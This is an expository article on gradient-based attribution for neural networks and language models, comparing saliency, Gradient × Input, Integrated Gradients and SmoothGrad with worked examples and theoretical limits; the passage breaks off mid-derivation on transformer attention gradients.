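# Do gradients on input embeddings reveal meaningful structure, or only a network's local sensitivity?

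## What a gradient on an input embedding measures

An input gradient is the set of partial derivatives of a network's output with respect to the numbers it takes as input. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if one of those numbers moved slightly while the others stayed fixed. Researchers have used input gradients to explain individual predictions since at least 2010, at first mostly for image classifiers, where the numbers are pixel values, and later for language models, where they are the coordinates of vectors that represent words. Many attribution methods, which score how much each pixel or word mattered, start from these gradients. These methods have had critics for nearly as long, because a derivative describes only an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of one input, and the people who compute it usually want to know about the network's behaviour beyond that neighbourhood.

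### From a sentence to one vector per token

A language model works on numbers, so software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called its token embedding. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* reports that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768 numbers in each embedding. The model learns these embeddings during training. Everything after the embedding lookup is continuous arithmetic, so we can compute gradients with respect to the numbers in an embedding, any of which can change by a thousandth even though a word like "France" can't.

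GPT-2 splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, so the input is five vectors, with 3,840 numbers in total. The network's layers turn these vectors into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

To compute a gradient, a researcher picks one output number, such as the logit for "Paris", and runs backpropagation, which is also used in training. By the chain rule, if f depends on x through h, then ∂f/∂x = ∂f/∂h · ∂h/∂x. Backpropagation multiplies and sums these local derivatives layer by layer, from the logit back to the embeddings. Training uses the derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the researcher uses the 3,840 derivatives with respect to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass produce all of them.

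In the notation that Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, use for text, the result for token i is

g_i = ∇_{x_i} f_c(x_1, …, x_n)

where x_i is the embedding of token i and f_c is the model's output for the class or next token c. Each g_i has as many coordinates as the embedding, so the prompt yields five vectors of 768 numbers. Each one depends on the whole sentence. The gradient on "France" in this prompt is a different vector from the gradient on "France" in a recipe.

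What the gradient measures also depends on which output the researcher differentiates. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores from before the softmax, because the probability of one class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. For language models, *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) proposes the gradient of a difference between two outputs. For the prompt above, the gradient of "Paris" minus "Rome" would highlight what favours one city over the other and cancel what merely makes a city name likely.

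### Three results from the same vector

Nobody can read 768 numbers per token, so every practical use reduces the gradient vector to fewer numbers. An example with two coordinates shows how much the result depends on the method of reduction. Suppose a token has the embedding (4, 3) and the gradient (3, −4).

The length of the gradient (its L2 norm) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. It measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in this token's vector, in the direction that affects the output most. The length is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a token that supports "Paris" from one that counts against it.

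Suppose the gradient on a token's embedding is (4, 3) and the embedding is (3, −4). The gradient has length 5, but its dot product with the embedding is 4·3 + 3·(−4) = 0, so measured this way, the token contributed nothing. Bastings and Filippova call the gradient's length sensitivity and the dot product saliency. They point out that a model can be sensitive at a position even though the embedding there contributed little to the prediction.

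The gradient points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. (If the researcher differentiates an error measure instead, moving in the opposite direction reduces the error.) A researcher can interpret this direction by comparing it with the steps between real tokens. Suppose another token sits at (5, 1). The step to it is (1, −2), and the dot product of that step with the gradient is 3 + 8 = 11, so the estimated effect of replacing the original token with this one is to raise the logit by 11. In general, the estimate for replacing token u with token v is (e_v − e_u) · g, where e is the embedding and g is the gradient. This estimate assumes that the function is linear between the two embeddings, and most of the points between them correspond to no token.

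The toy gradient has so far given 5, 0 and 11. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) also lists the mean of the coordinates and the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm) among the summaries used for language, and for the toy gradient these are −0.5 and 7. Two papers that both report "gradient importance" may well be reporting different quantities.

### Four standard methods

**Raw saliency** uses the size of the gradient itself:

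saliency_i = |∂f/∂x_i| for a single number, or ‖g_i‖ for a token's whole vector.

Simonyan and colleagues applied input gradients to deep image classifiers in 2013, crediting a similar technique from 2010. Their argument begins with a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel affects the output. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the gradient. On this reading, the pixels with the largest gradients are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object.

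"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used gradient maps to seed a colour-based segmentation that located objects, though its network had learned only from image labels. In the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects, the method got 46.4% error, against 29.9% for the winner, which did train on object positions. The gradients evidently carried information about where objects were, but the result doesn't show how much of the score came from the colour segmentation.

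**Gradient × Input** multiplies the gradient by the input:

score_i = x_i · g_i

Multiplying the gradient by the input is usually traced to Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, although Misha Denil and colleagues had used the dot-product form on text a little earlier. The product is a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. This is the token-swap estimate from above, with the zero vector as the replacement and the sign reversed. For images, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the product can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

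**Integrated Gradients** replaces the single gradient with an average along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here x′ is the baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, more contentiously, all-zero embeddings for text. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along this line. The paper found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

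The method's main appeal is completeness, meaning that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). To prove this, let h(α) be the output at position α on the line. By the chain rule, h′(α) is the sum over all coordinates of (x_i − x′_i) times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating h′ from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), and integrating the sum term by term gives the total of the IG scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that Gradient × Input is the one-step version of the same calculation with a baseline of zero. Completeness does not guarantee that each input's share of the total is right.

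**SmoothGrad**, from the 2017 paper by Smilkov and colleagues, averages gradients over n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k), with each ε_k drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues noticed that raw gradient maps of images look speckled. To find out why, they moved from one image to another that looked identical to people, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The network classified every image along the path correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. The researchers suspected that much of the speckle is meaningless small-scale variation, in which case a local average should be more informative than the value at any one point. They also acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. To get a local average, they added noise to copies of an image and averaged the gradients.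 Judging by eye, they found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range gave the best maps, and that using more than about 50 copies made little difference.

Sarpong and Commey derive that SmoothGrad's signed average is, in expectation, the exact gradient of the network blurred with the same noise. They add that this identity fails for the common variant that averages absolute values. Both versions still measure a slope, but over a wider neighbourhood than a single gradient does.

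### When the slope is zero and the effect is not

The standard counterexample to reading a gradient as importance comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. It needs one input and one ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, which returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so two of the four methods, raw saliency and Gradient × Input, assign x a score of 0. But x accounts for the entire output, since moving it from 2 to the baseline of 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

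Integrated Gradients handles this case because it averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. Potts (2022) runs this example in a notebook for a Stanford course and gets 0 from Gradient × Input and 1 from Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad's result depends on the noise level. With σ = 0.2, a tenth of the input, the average slope at x = 2 is less than one in a million, because almost no noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope changes. With σ = 1, the average is about 0.16.

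This flattening is called saturation. The opposite error also occurs. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) consider a unit, ReLU(x − 10), that outputs zero until its input passes 10. Just above that threshold the output is tiny, but the slope has already jumped from 0 to 1, so Gradient × Input jumps too.

| | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.1 |
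|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 10.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fall in output when x goes to 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The match between the last two rows is weak evidence for Integrated Gradients, because completeness forces it when there is only one input. Shrikumar and colleagues also give an example with two inputs, where the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and a = b = 1. Both gradients are 0. Setting either input to zero changes nothing, because the other alone keeps the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. A text classifier could be in this position with a review that contains two words, each sufficient for the classification. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline assigns 1/2 to each input. Deleting one word at a time assigns 0 to each, so a test that removes single tokens can miss the same effect that the gradient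 misses.

The 2016 paper has one example of this in a trained network. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on DNA sequences 200 letters long, where the positive class required two patterns, GATA and CAGATG, to occur together. In the sequence they plotted, Gradient × Input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input, found both patterns. This is weak evidence, since it is a single plot from the people proposing the alternative, but it does show that a gradient score can miss an input the task required.

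### Three things a reader may want to know

Someone who computes a gradient for "The capital of France is" may have any of three questions in mind.

The *nudge question* is how the logit for "Paris" would change if the numbers that represent "France" shifted very slightly. The gradient measures this exactly, by definition.

The *replacement question* is what would happen if a different token were in that place. The direct way to answer it is to change the token and run the model again. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, recommends changing "France" to "Italy" and checking that the output becomes "Rome". Doing this for every token takes one run per token plus one for the original, while the gradient takes a single backward pass. That saving was a reason to want gradients as a substitute, though it is modest for a short prompt. The question must also specify the replacement,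 because another country, a mask token, a zero vector and a plain deletion can all give different answers. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this kind.

The *learned-use question* is what the model has learned to rely on, such as whether it finds capitals by reading the name of the country, in this prompt and in others like it. It concerns how the trained function behaves over many inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of what people hope to learn. They trained a network to predict what type of answer a question calls for. Integrated Gradients linked the phrase "how many" to numeric answers, which is sensible, and the name "charles" to yes-or-no answers, which looks like an accident of the training data.

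The dispute over gradients is whether an answer to the nudge question also answers the other two. For a linear model it does. The slope is the same everywhere, so the estimate for any replacement is exact, and the slopes and one constant are everything the model has learned. Even then, an input with a steeper slope doesn't always contribute more to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of capital after ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The second investment has a much steeper slope, but an investor who put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second gets 10,500 from the first and only 1,000 from the second. Which investment matters more depends on whether the investor is explaining the present total or deciding where to put more money.

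Ancona and colleagues call the slope a local attribution and the contribution relative to a baseline a global one. ("Global" here still refers to a single input, not to a whole dataset.) Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use the same terms and write that in practical networks the two notions almost always pick out entirely different features. The slope is enough to calculate the contribution in a linear model, but it may not be in a deep network. The disagreement is about how badly it fails in actual networks on real inputs, which toy functions cannot settle. Defenders of gradients can accept every toy example above and still hold that trained networks are close enough to linear around real sentences for the slope to be a useful guide. Critics agree with Shrikumar and colleagues (2017), who argued that a plain gradient describes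 the output only at the specific input and ignores how it behaves over a range.

### Ground truth about the data and about the model

Testing whether gradients on input embeddings reveal meaningful structure requires a ground truth to compare them with. That ground truth can be about the data, meaning which inputs carry information about the label, or about the model, meaning which inputs its output depends on.

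A model may ignore a feature that predicts the label in its training data. For example, every positive review in a set of film reviews might contain both the word "excellent" and a five-star symbol, while no negative review contains either. Each feature predicts the label perfectly, so a classifier trained on these reviews may use only the star. An attribution that gives "excellent" a score of zero would then describe the model correctly but miss the word's relationship to the label in the data.

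Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, made this distinction for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit among features by averaging what each adds to the others. They argued that neither kind of truth is better in general, and different choices did better in their two examples, credit risk and biological discovery. The distinction is still in use. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a system that estimates feature importance from data and predictions without access to the model, so it can aim only at truth about the data. Computing a gradient, by contrast, requires the model, and anything the gradient reveals about the data must come through what the model learned.

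Attribution methods are difficult to evaluate because, for most networks, nobody has the ground truth about the model. Yang (2019) gave this reason in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, and built a dataset and models for which the relative importance of features is known in advance. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, noted that the field had not even agreed on what "attribution" means, and modified existing datasets to create a known answer. Both approaches have to infer what the model learned from how the data was built. High accuracy is not enough to justify that inference because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network that is 100% accurate on a dataset need not have learned the rule that generated the labels. *AttributionLab* therefore designs the network by hand along with the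 data, but acknowledges that results from designed networks alone may be biased.

Human judgement is the weakest substitute for either kind of truth. One common test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object in a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a picture of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients marked pixels on both. The box test counts the leaf pixels as mistakes, although the network may have used the leaf to recognise the butterfly.

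## What mathematics says a gradient can and cannot tell

In any nonlinear model, the gradient varies from input to input. How much it can mislead a researcher depends on how quickly it varies, which output they differentiate, and what they want to conclude.

### How wrong a first-order estimate can be

Let f be a model's output and let Δ be a change to its input, such as the step from the embedding of "France" to the embedding of "Italy". If f has continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives

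f(x + Δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·Δ + ½ Δᵀ H(ξ) Δ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slope changes. It is evaluated at ξ, some point on the straight line between x and x + Δ. The gradient supplies the middle term, and the last term is the error from using only the first two terms.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, apply this to the log-probability that a language model assigns to its next token. When a researcher masks some of the earlier tokens and uses gradients to estimate the effect, the error is exactly the size of the last term, so

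error ≤ ½ ‖H(ξ)‖ · ‖Δ‖²

where ‖H(ξ)‖ is the largest curvature in any direction, ignoring sign. If the curvature stays about the same, halving the step cuts the bound to a quarter.

One of their examples is the softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth approximation of ReLU. At z = −5 it is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.0067. The table compares the change that this slope predicts with the true change.

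| Step up from z = −5 | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00067 | 0.00070 |
| 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.0043 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 1.31 |

The estimate is 5% too low for the smallest step and misses almost the entire effect of the largest. The curvature of softplus never exceeds 0.25, so the bound on the error for the step of 6 is 4.5, and the actual error is 1.27.

For language models, the bound is correct but hard to use. It depends on the curvature along the whole line, so measuring the curvature only at x gives no guarantee. The full Hessian for the five-token GPT-2 prompt has 3,840² (about 14.7 million) entries, so Pramanik and colleagues estimate parts of it by multiplying it with random vectors. Researchers also can't shrink the step, because the distance from "France" to "Italy" is fixed once training ends. In ReLU networks, the formula doesn't apply across the kinks. For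 example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has zero curvature everywhere except at x = 1, and the whole error comes from that point.

When several tokens change at once, the first-order estimate of their combined effect is the sum of the estimates for each change. Any extra effect of combining the changes comes from terms that the first-order estimate omits, including the entries of H that link one token's coordinates to another's.

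Pramanik and colleagues also state that if every curvature has size at least μ, the error is at least ½μ‖Δ‖². This is wrong when curvatures of opposite sign cancel, so high curvature makes a large error possible but not certain. For example, the function ½(a² − b²) has curvatures of 1 and −1. Its gradient at (0, 0) is zero, which predicts no change, and a step to (1, 1) does leave the function at 0.

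Averaging gradients along a path doesn't remove the difficulty. The same paper contains the example of ReLU(a + b − 2) at a = b = 0, with a = b = −1 as the baseline. The function is 0 along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to both inputs, although raising a to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. The zeros correctly describe the difference in output between the baseline and the input, but they don't show how the function behaves beyond the input.

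### Identical predictions, different gradients

The curvature bound takes for granted that the gradient at least describes the model's predictions at the point where the researcher computes it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that for a single logit this can fail. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by

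p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and every term of its denominator by exp(g(x)). This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g, where g can be any differentiable function.

A toy model with two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, chooses between "Paris" and "Rome". Its logit for "Paris" is 2x₁ and its logit for "Rome" is always 0, so x₂ has no effect. A second version of the model adds 100x₂ to both logits.

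| At x₁ = x₂ = 1 | Original model | With 100x₂ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for Paris and Rome | 2 and 0 | 102 and 100 |
| Probability of Paris | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the Paris logit | (2, 0) | (2, 100) |
| Gradient of Paris minus Rome | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of Paris | (0.24, 0) | (0.24, 0) |

In the second model, x₂ has no effect on any prediction, even though the gradient of the "Paris" logit is fifty times as large for x₂ as for x₁.

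Someone could edit an ordinary language model by hand to change its logit gradients without changing its output probabilities. The final layer typically computes each token's logit as the dot product of a hidden vector h(x) and that token's output vector. Adding a fixed vector c to every output vector adds the same amount, c·h(x), to every logit. If the model's output vectors are separate from its input embeddings, the edited model generates the same text with the same probabilities, but the gradient of each individual logit is different.

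The last two rows of the table are the reply. A difference between two logits cancels g before anyone differentiates. For the log-probability the gradient is

∇ log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

Adding ∇g to every ∇f_j adds ∇g to the first term and subtracts it again in the second, because the probabilities sum to one. Srinivas and Fleuret give this derivation for the standard training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct class. The argument therefore counts against the gradient of a single raw logit, not against gradients in general. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the single-logit gradient in 2013, and many later papers copied them. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients have the same fault when applied to a single logit, as does a removal test that measures the drop in one logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend scoring such tests by probabilities or accuracy.

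Log-probabilities have a different problem because their gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain. With two classes, the gradient of log p equals the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by 1 − p, so when the model is 99.99% sure, the log-probability's gradient is ten thousand times smaller and small accidents of training can outweigh it. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, provided the researcher has a sensible alternative such as "Rome" to compare with.

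None of this shows that trained networks contain a large, arbitrary g. The training loss is the same for any g, yet single-logit gradients of real classifiers often look orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the logits also encode a rough model of what inputs in each class look like, and they test this by changing how networks are trained.

Their paper makes a separate argument about the gradient of the loss, which also applies to other outputs, such as a logit difference. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss changes it by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, the change in the loss would be too small to notice, but the slope along that coordinate could shift by 1,000. This is an extreme form of the curvature problem, since the ripple's second derivative reaches a billion. Unlike the softmax shift, the ripple slightly alters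 the function, and averaging over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, removes it almost completely when the noise is much wider than the ripple. The swings that Smilkov and colleagues saw in the derivatives of image classifiers suggest that real networks have something similar but milder.

### Why completeness doesn't help with nearby changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that completeness, the main appeal of Integrated Gradients, can make attributions less useful for determining how a model behaves near the input.

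They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ and the others stay fixed. The user must choose between two answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", by applying a rule to the attribution alone. The rule's specificity is the probability of choosing the first answer when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second answer when it is true. Each is the worst case over all models in the class for which that answer is true. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and always choosing the second answer gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, so the two add up to 1 when the user guesses.

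The theorem covers methods that are complete and also "linear", which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular way to estimate Shapley values, have both properties. There are two assumptions:

- The baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. An all-black image or an all-zero embedding normally does.
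- The class of models must be rich enough to include functions that follow either candidate answer inside the neighbourhood and continue outside it in two linear pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough, and linear models are not.

Under these assumptions, specificity and sensitivity never add up to more than 1, whatever rule the user adopts.

Two functions of one feature show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be x = 2, and compare

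A(x) = x/2

B(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, model A rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1 and then falls to 1. Both outputs increase by 1 overall, and with only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal that increase, so every complete method assigns the feature 1 in both models. But if x increases to 2.2, A rises to 1.1 and B drops to 0.8, so a loan applicant who took the positive attribution as advice to increase x would do well under A and badly under B. The plain gradient at x = 2 distinguishes the two models, since it is ½ for A and −1 for B.

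The general proof uses the same freedom. For any behaviour near the input and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both, by changing the function outside the neighbourhood until the difference from the baseline gives the chosen score. A score of zero therefore doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature, and a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature increases the output.

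The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete and involves no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, if δ is small enough, the gradient can separate without error the features for which changes of up to δ move the output by at most δε/2 from those for which such changes move it by more than δε. If the second derivative never exceeds M in magnitude, curvature shifts the output by at most ½Mδ² from the gradient's linear estimate, so any δ below ε/(2M) is small enough. (The proposition as printed allows a single δ for any class of differentiable models. This is too broad, because a constant function and a function with a flat spot much narrower than δ can both have a gradient of zero.) Their results therefore establish that the gradient can be used to tell reliably whether a small change to a feature moves the output, and that Integrated Gradients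 may fail even at this task.

Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training could produce only well-behaved networks, so a worst case over all models may never turn up in practice. To find out, they trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables on subjects such as the origin of wines and credit approval, and three of them sets of small images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and tested how well each method predicted whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the output varied more with that feature than with most others. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to outputs near the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

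The results on tabular data fit the theory well. The image results are harder to interpret because each "feature" was a single pixel, and one pixel seldom affects a classifier's output much. They also date from 2022 and come from small networks, a setting very different from word embeddings.

Instead of attribution, the paper proposes running the model on many changed inputs. For ten features and a model whose slope never exceeds 1, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, and to be right at least nine times in ten. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so an exhaustive search through a 768-number embedding is infeasible, but testing one particular token swap takes only one extra run.

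### Features that matter to the model and not to the target

A gradient can also mislead someone who wants to learn about the data, even when the model is linear and the gradient describes it perfectly.

Suppose a model has to predict the weight of some fruit, s, from two inputs. The first is a scale reading of the fruit and its bowl together, x₁ = s + d, and the second is the bowl's weight from its label, x₂ = d. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the two inputs matter equally when judged by gradient size. But if people choose bowls at random, the bowl's weight is unrelated to the fruit's, and x₂ alone doesn't help predict s.

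Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable: it improves a prediction by removing noise from another input, without being informative itself. The equations are those of *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), and the point is older. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made it in 2014 about the weights of linear models, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of attribution methods do with it. In their version the two inputs contain separate noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and only the first input contains the signal. The best classifier then has weights in the ratio

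w₂ / w₁ = −c·s₁ / s₂

With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the uninformative input's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative one's, so keeping only the top-scoring features favors the wrong input.

Integrated Gradients doesn't solve this. For a linear model it gives x₂ the score w₂(x₂ − x₂′), which is zero only if x₂ equals its baseline. (Wilming and colleagues print a different formula, which is wrong for a linear model, but they correctly conclude that the suppressor generally gets a non-zero score.) LIME and SHAP also assign importance to x₂. The usual check on attributions, removing a feature to see whether performance drops, has the same problem. Removing x₂ leaves the model with only s + d, so its predictions get worse and x₂ appears important.

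The methods that gave x₂ a score of zero all use statistics of the data as well as the model. The simplest, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the fruit example, the output is s, which varies with x₁ and is unrelated to x₂, so x₂ gets exactly zero.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that people who see a feature marked as important assume it has a statistical connection with the target, and that a method which breaks this assumption can't serve the purposes people have for it. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Whether the output changes with x₂ depends on how x₂ changes. If someone puts the fruit in a heavier bowl, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output stays the same, but if someone mistypes the bowl's weight, x₂ changes alone and the output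 is wrong.

The gradient correctly describes the second case and is true of the model, but readers go wrong when they treat it as a claim about the target. Chen and colleagues would add that whether a reader needs to know about the model or the target depends on the job. Someone checking how the fruit model would respond to a faulty label needs the −1, while someone trying to find out what predicts the weight of fruit has no use for it.

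Confusing the two can cause harm. Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute. If scores on an aptitude test fall with age for reasons unrelated to the job, the model may use age to correct for this. An auditor who sees a large gradient on age and deletes that input would leave the test score uncorrected, and the model would then penalise older applicants. Similarly, *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a model may respond to a watermark's pixels only to subtract them from the photograph, rather than to use the watermark as a shortcut to the label.

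The rule that important features must be associated with the target also has a weakness. *cc-Shapley* (2026) objects that features can be informative together when neither is informative alone. The simplest case is two fair coins, each scored +1 or −1, where the target is their product. The two coins together determine the target, but neither is associated with it alone, so under the rule neither can count as important. The gradient of x₁·x₂ is (x₂, x₁), and both components are always nonzero here, so the gradient marks both coins as important. This is awkward for Haufe and colleagues, who list the discovery of unknown genetic interactions among the purposes that require the rule. Wilming and colleagues did say that they had studied a linear case and left interactions to later work.

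It is uncertain how often suppressors distort attributions in practice. Haufe and colleagues say suppressors are widespread in real data. In their example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, yet a model needs age to judge whether a blood pressure is high. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) was more cautious, describing the effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

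### Useful advice can't always be stable

Critics often call gradients unstable because two nearly identical inputs can have very different gradients. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that some instability is unavoidable for any attribution method meant to show people how to change a model's decision.

Recourse means changing an input to get a better decision, as when a rejected applicant asks what to change. Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a good enough outcome whenever one is within reach. They call it robust if it is continuous, meaning that it doesn't jump when the input changes slightly. They prove that, for almost any definition of a good enough outcome, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

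The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. If x is below −0.75, only moving left works, and if x is above 0.75, only moving right works. Between those values, either direction works. A recourse-sensitive attribution must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no direction even though both would work.

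The plain gradient of x² is 2x, and so is SmoothGrad's average. Both are continuous, and both fail at x = 0, where they are zero even though moving in either direction increases x². Fokkema and colleagues also give a more realistic example, in which an automatic check accepts a portrait if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. When the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero at every pixel, so the map is blank, although making the background sufficiently lighter or darker would get the portrait accepted.

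Integrated Gradients can fail over a much wider range. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0, its score is exp(−x²) − 1, which is negative on both sides of zero. The output falls fastest to the left when x is negative and to the right when x is positive, so the score's sign must give the wrong direction on one side.

The conflict goes away for linear models, and for yes-or-no decisions where the acceptable inputs form a convex region, because there is then always a single nearest acceptable input, and it moves smoothly as x moves. In other cases, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of directions instead of one, and they would give up robustness before recourse. A sudden change in a gradient map therefore doesn't prove that the map is meaningless, since the best direction may have changed.

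A similar conflict arises between models trained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. Two equally good models can rely on two correlated features in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must match each model's order, and a stable ranking must be the same for both models, so a ranking that is both faithful and stable must leave that pair unordered.

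In the film review example from the previous section, one classifier may rely on the word "excellent" and another, equally accurate, on the five-star symbol. A gradient can show which cue a particular classifier relies on, but retraining the classifier from a different random start may change the answer.

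## How attention and normalisation distort gradients in transformers

GPT-2 is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A few operations in a transformer affect gradients in ways simple enough to work out by hand, so we can predict where Gradient × Input will go wrong and sometimes by how much. Researchers have used these calculations to change how gradients flow backwards through the network. The changed gradients do much better in tests, but they no longer measure local sensitivity.

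### From the embedding to the logit

A transformer holds one vector for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. In "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "is", so attention heads have to move information about "France" to that position. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The attention score a_j is the dot product of the query at "is" and the key at position j, scaled by a constant. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights s_j, which are positive and add up to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the values V_j, Σ s_j V_j, so the scores determine how much each position's value contributes to the output.

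Layer normalisation keeps the vectors at a standard size. For each token, it computes

LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

where the mean and variance run over the vector's coordinates and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁶, that prevents division by zero. (A learned rescaling follows, which makes no difference to the argument.) A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates.

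### Attention scores that back each other up

Let z be the logit and let g_j = ∂z/∂s_j be the rate at which it rises with the attention weight at position j. Raising the score a_j raises s_j at the rate s_j(1 − s_j) and lowers every other weight s_k at the rate s_k s_j, because the weights must still add up to one. By the chain rule,

∂z/∂a_j = g_j s_j(1 − s_j) − Σ_{k≠j} g_k s_k s_j

Since 1 − s_j is the sum of the other weights, this simplifies to

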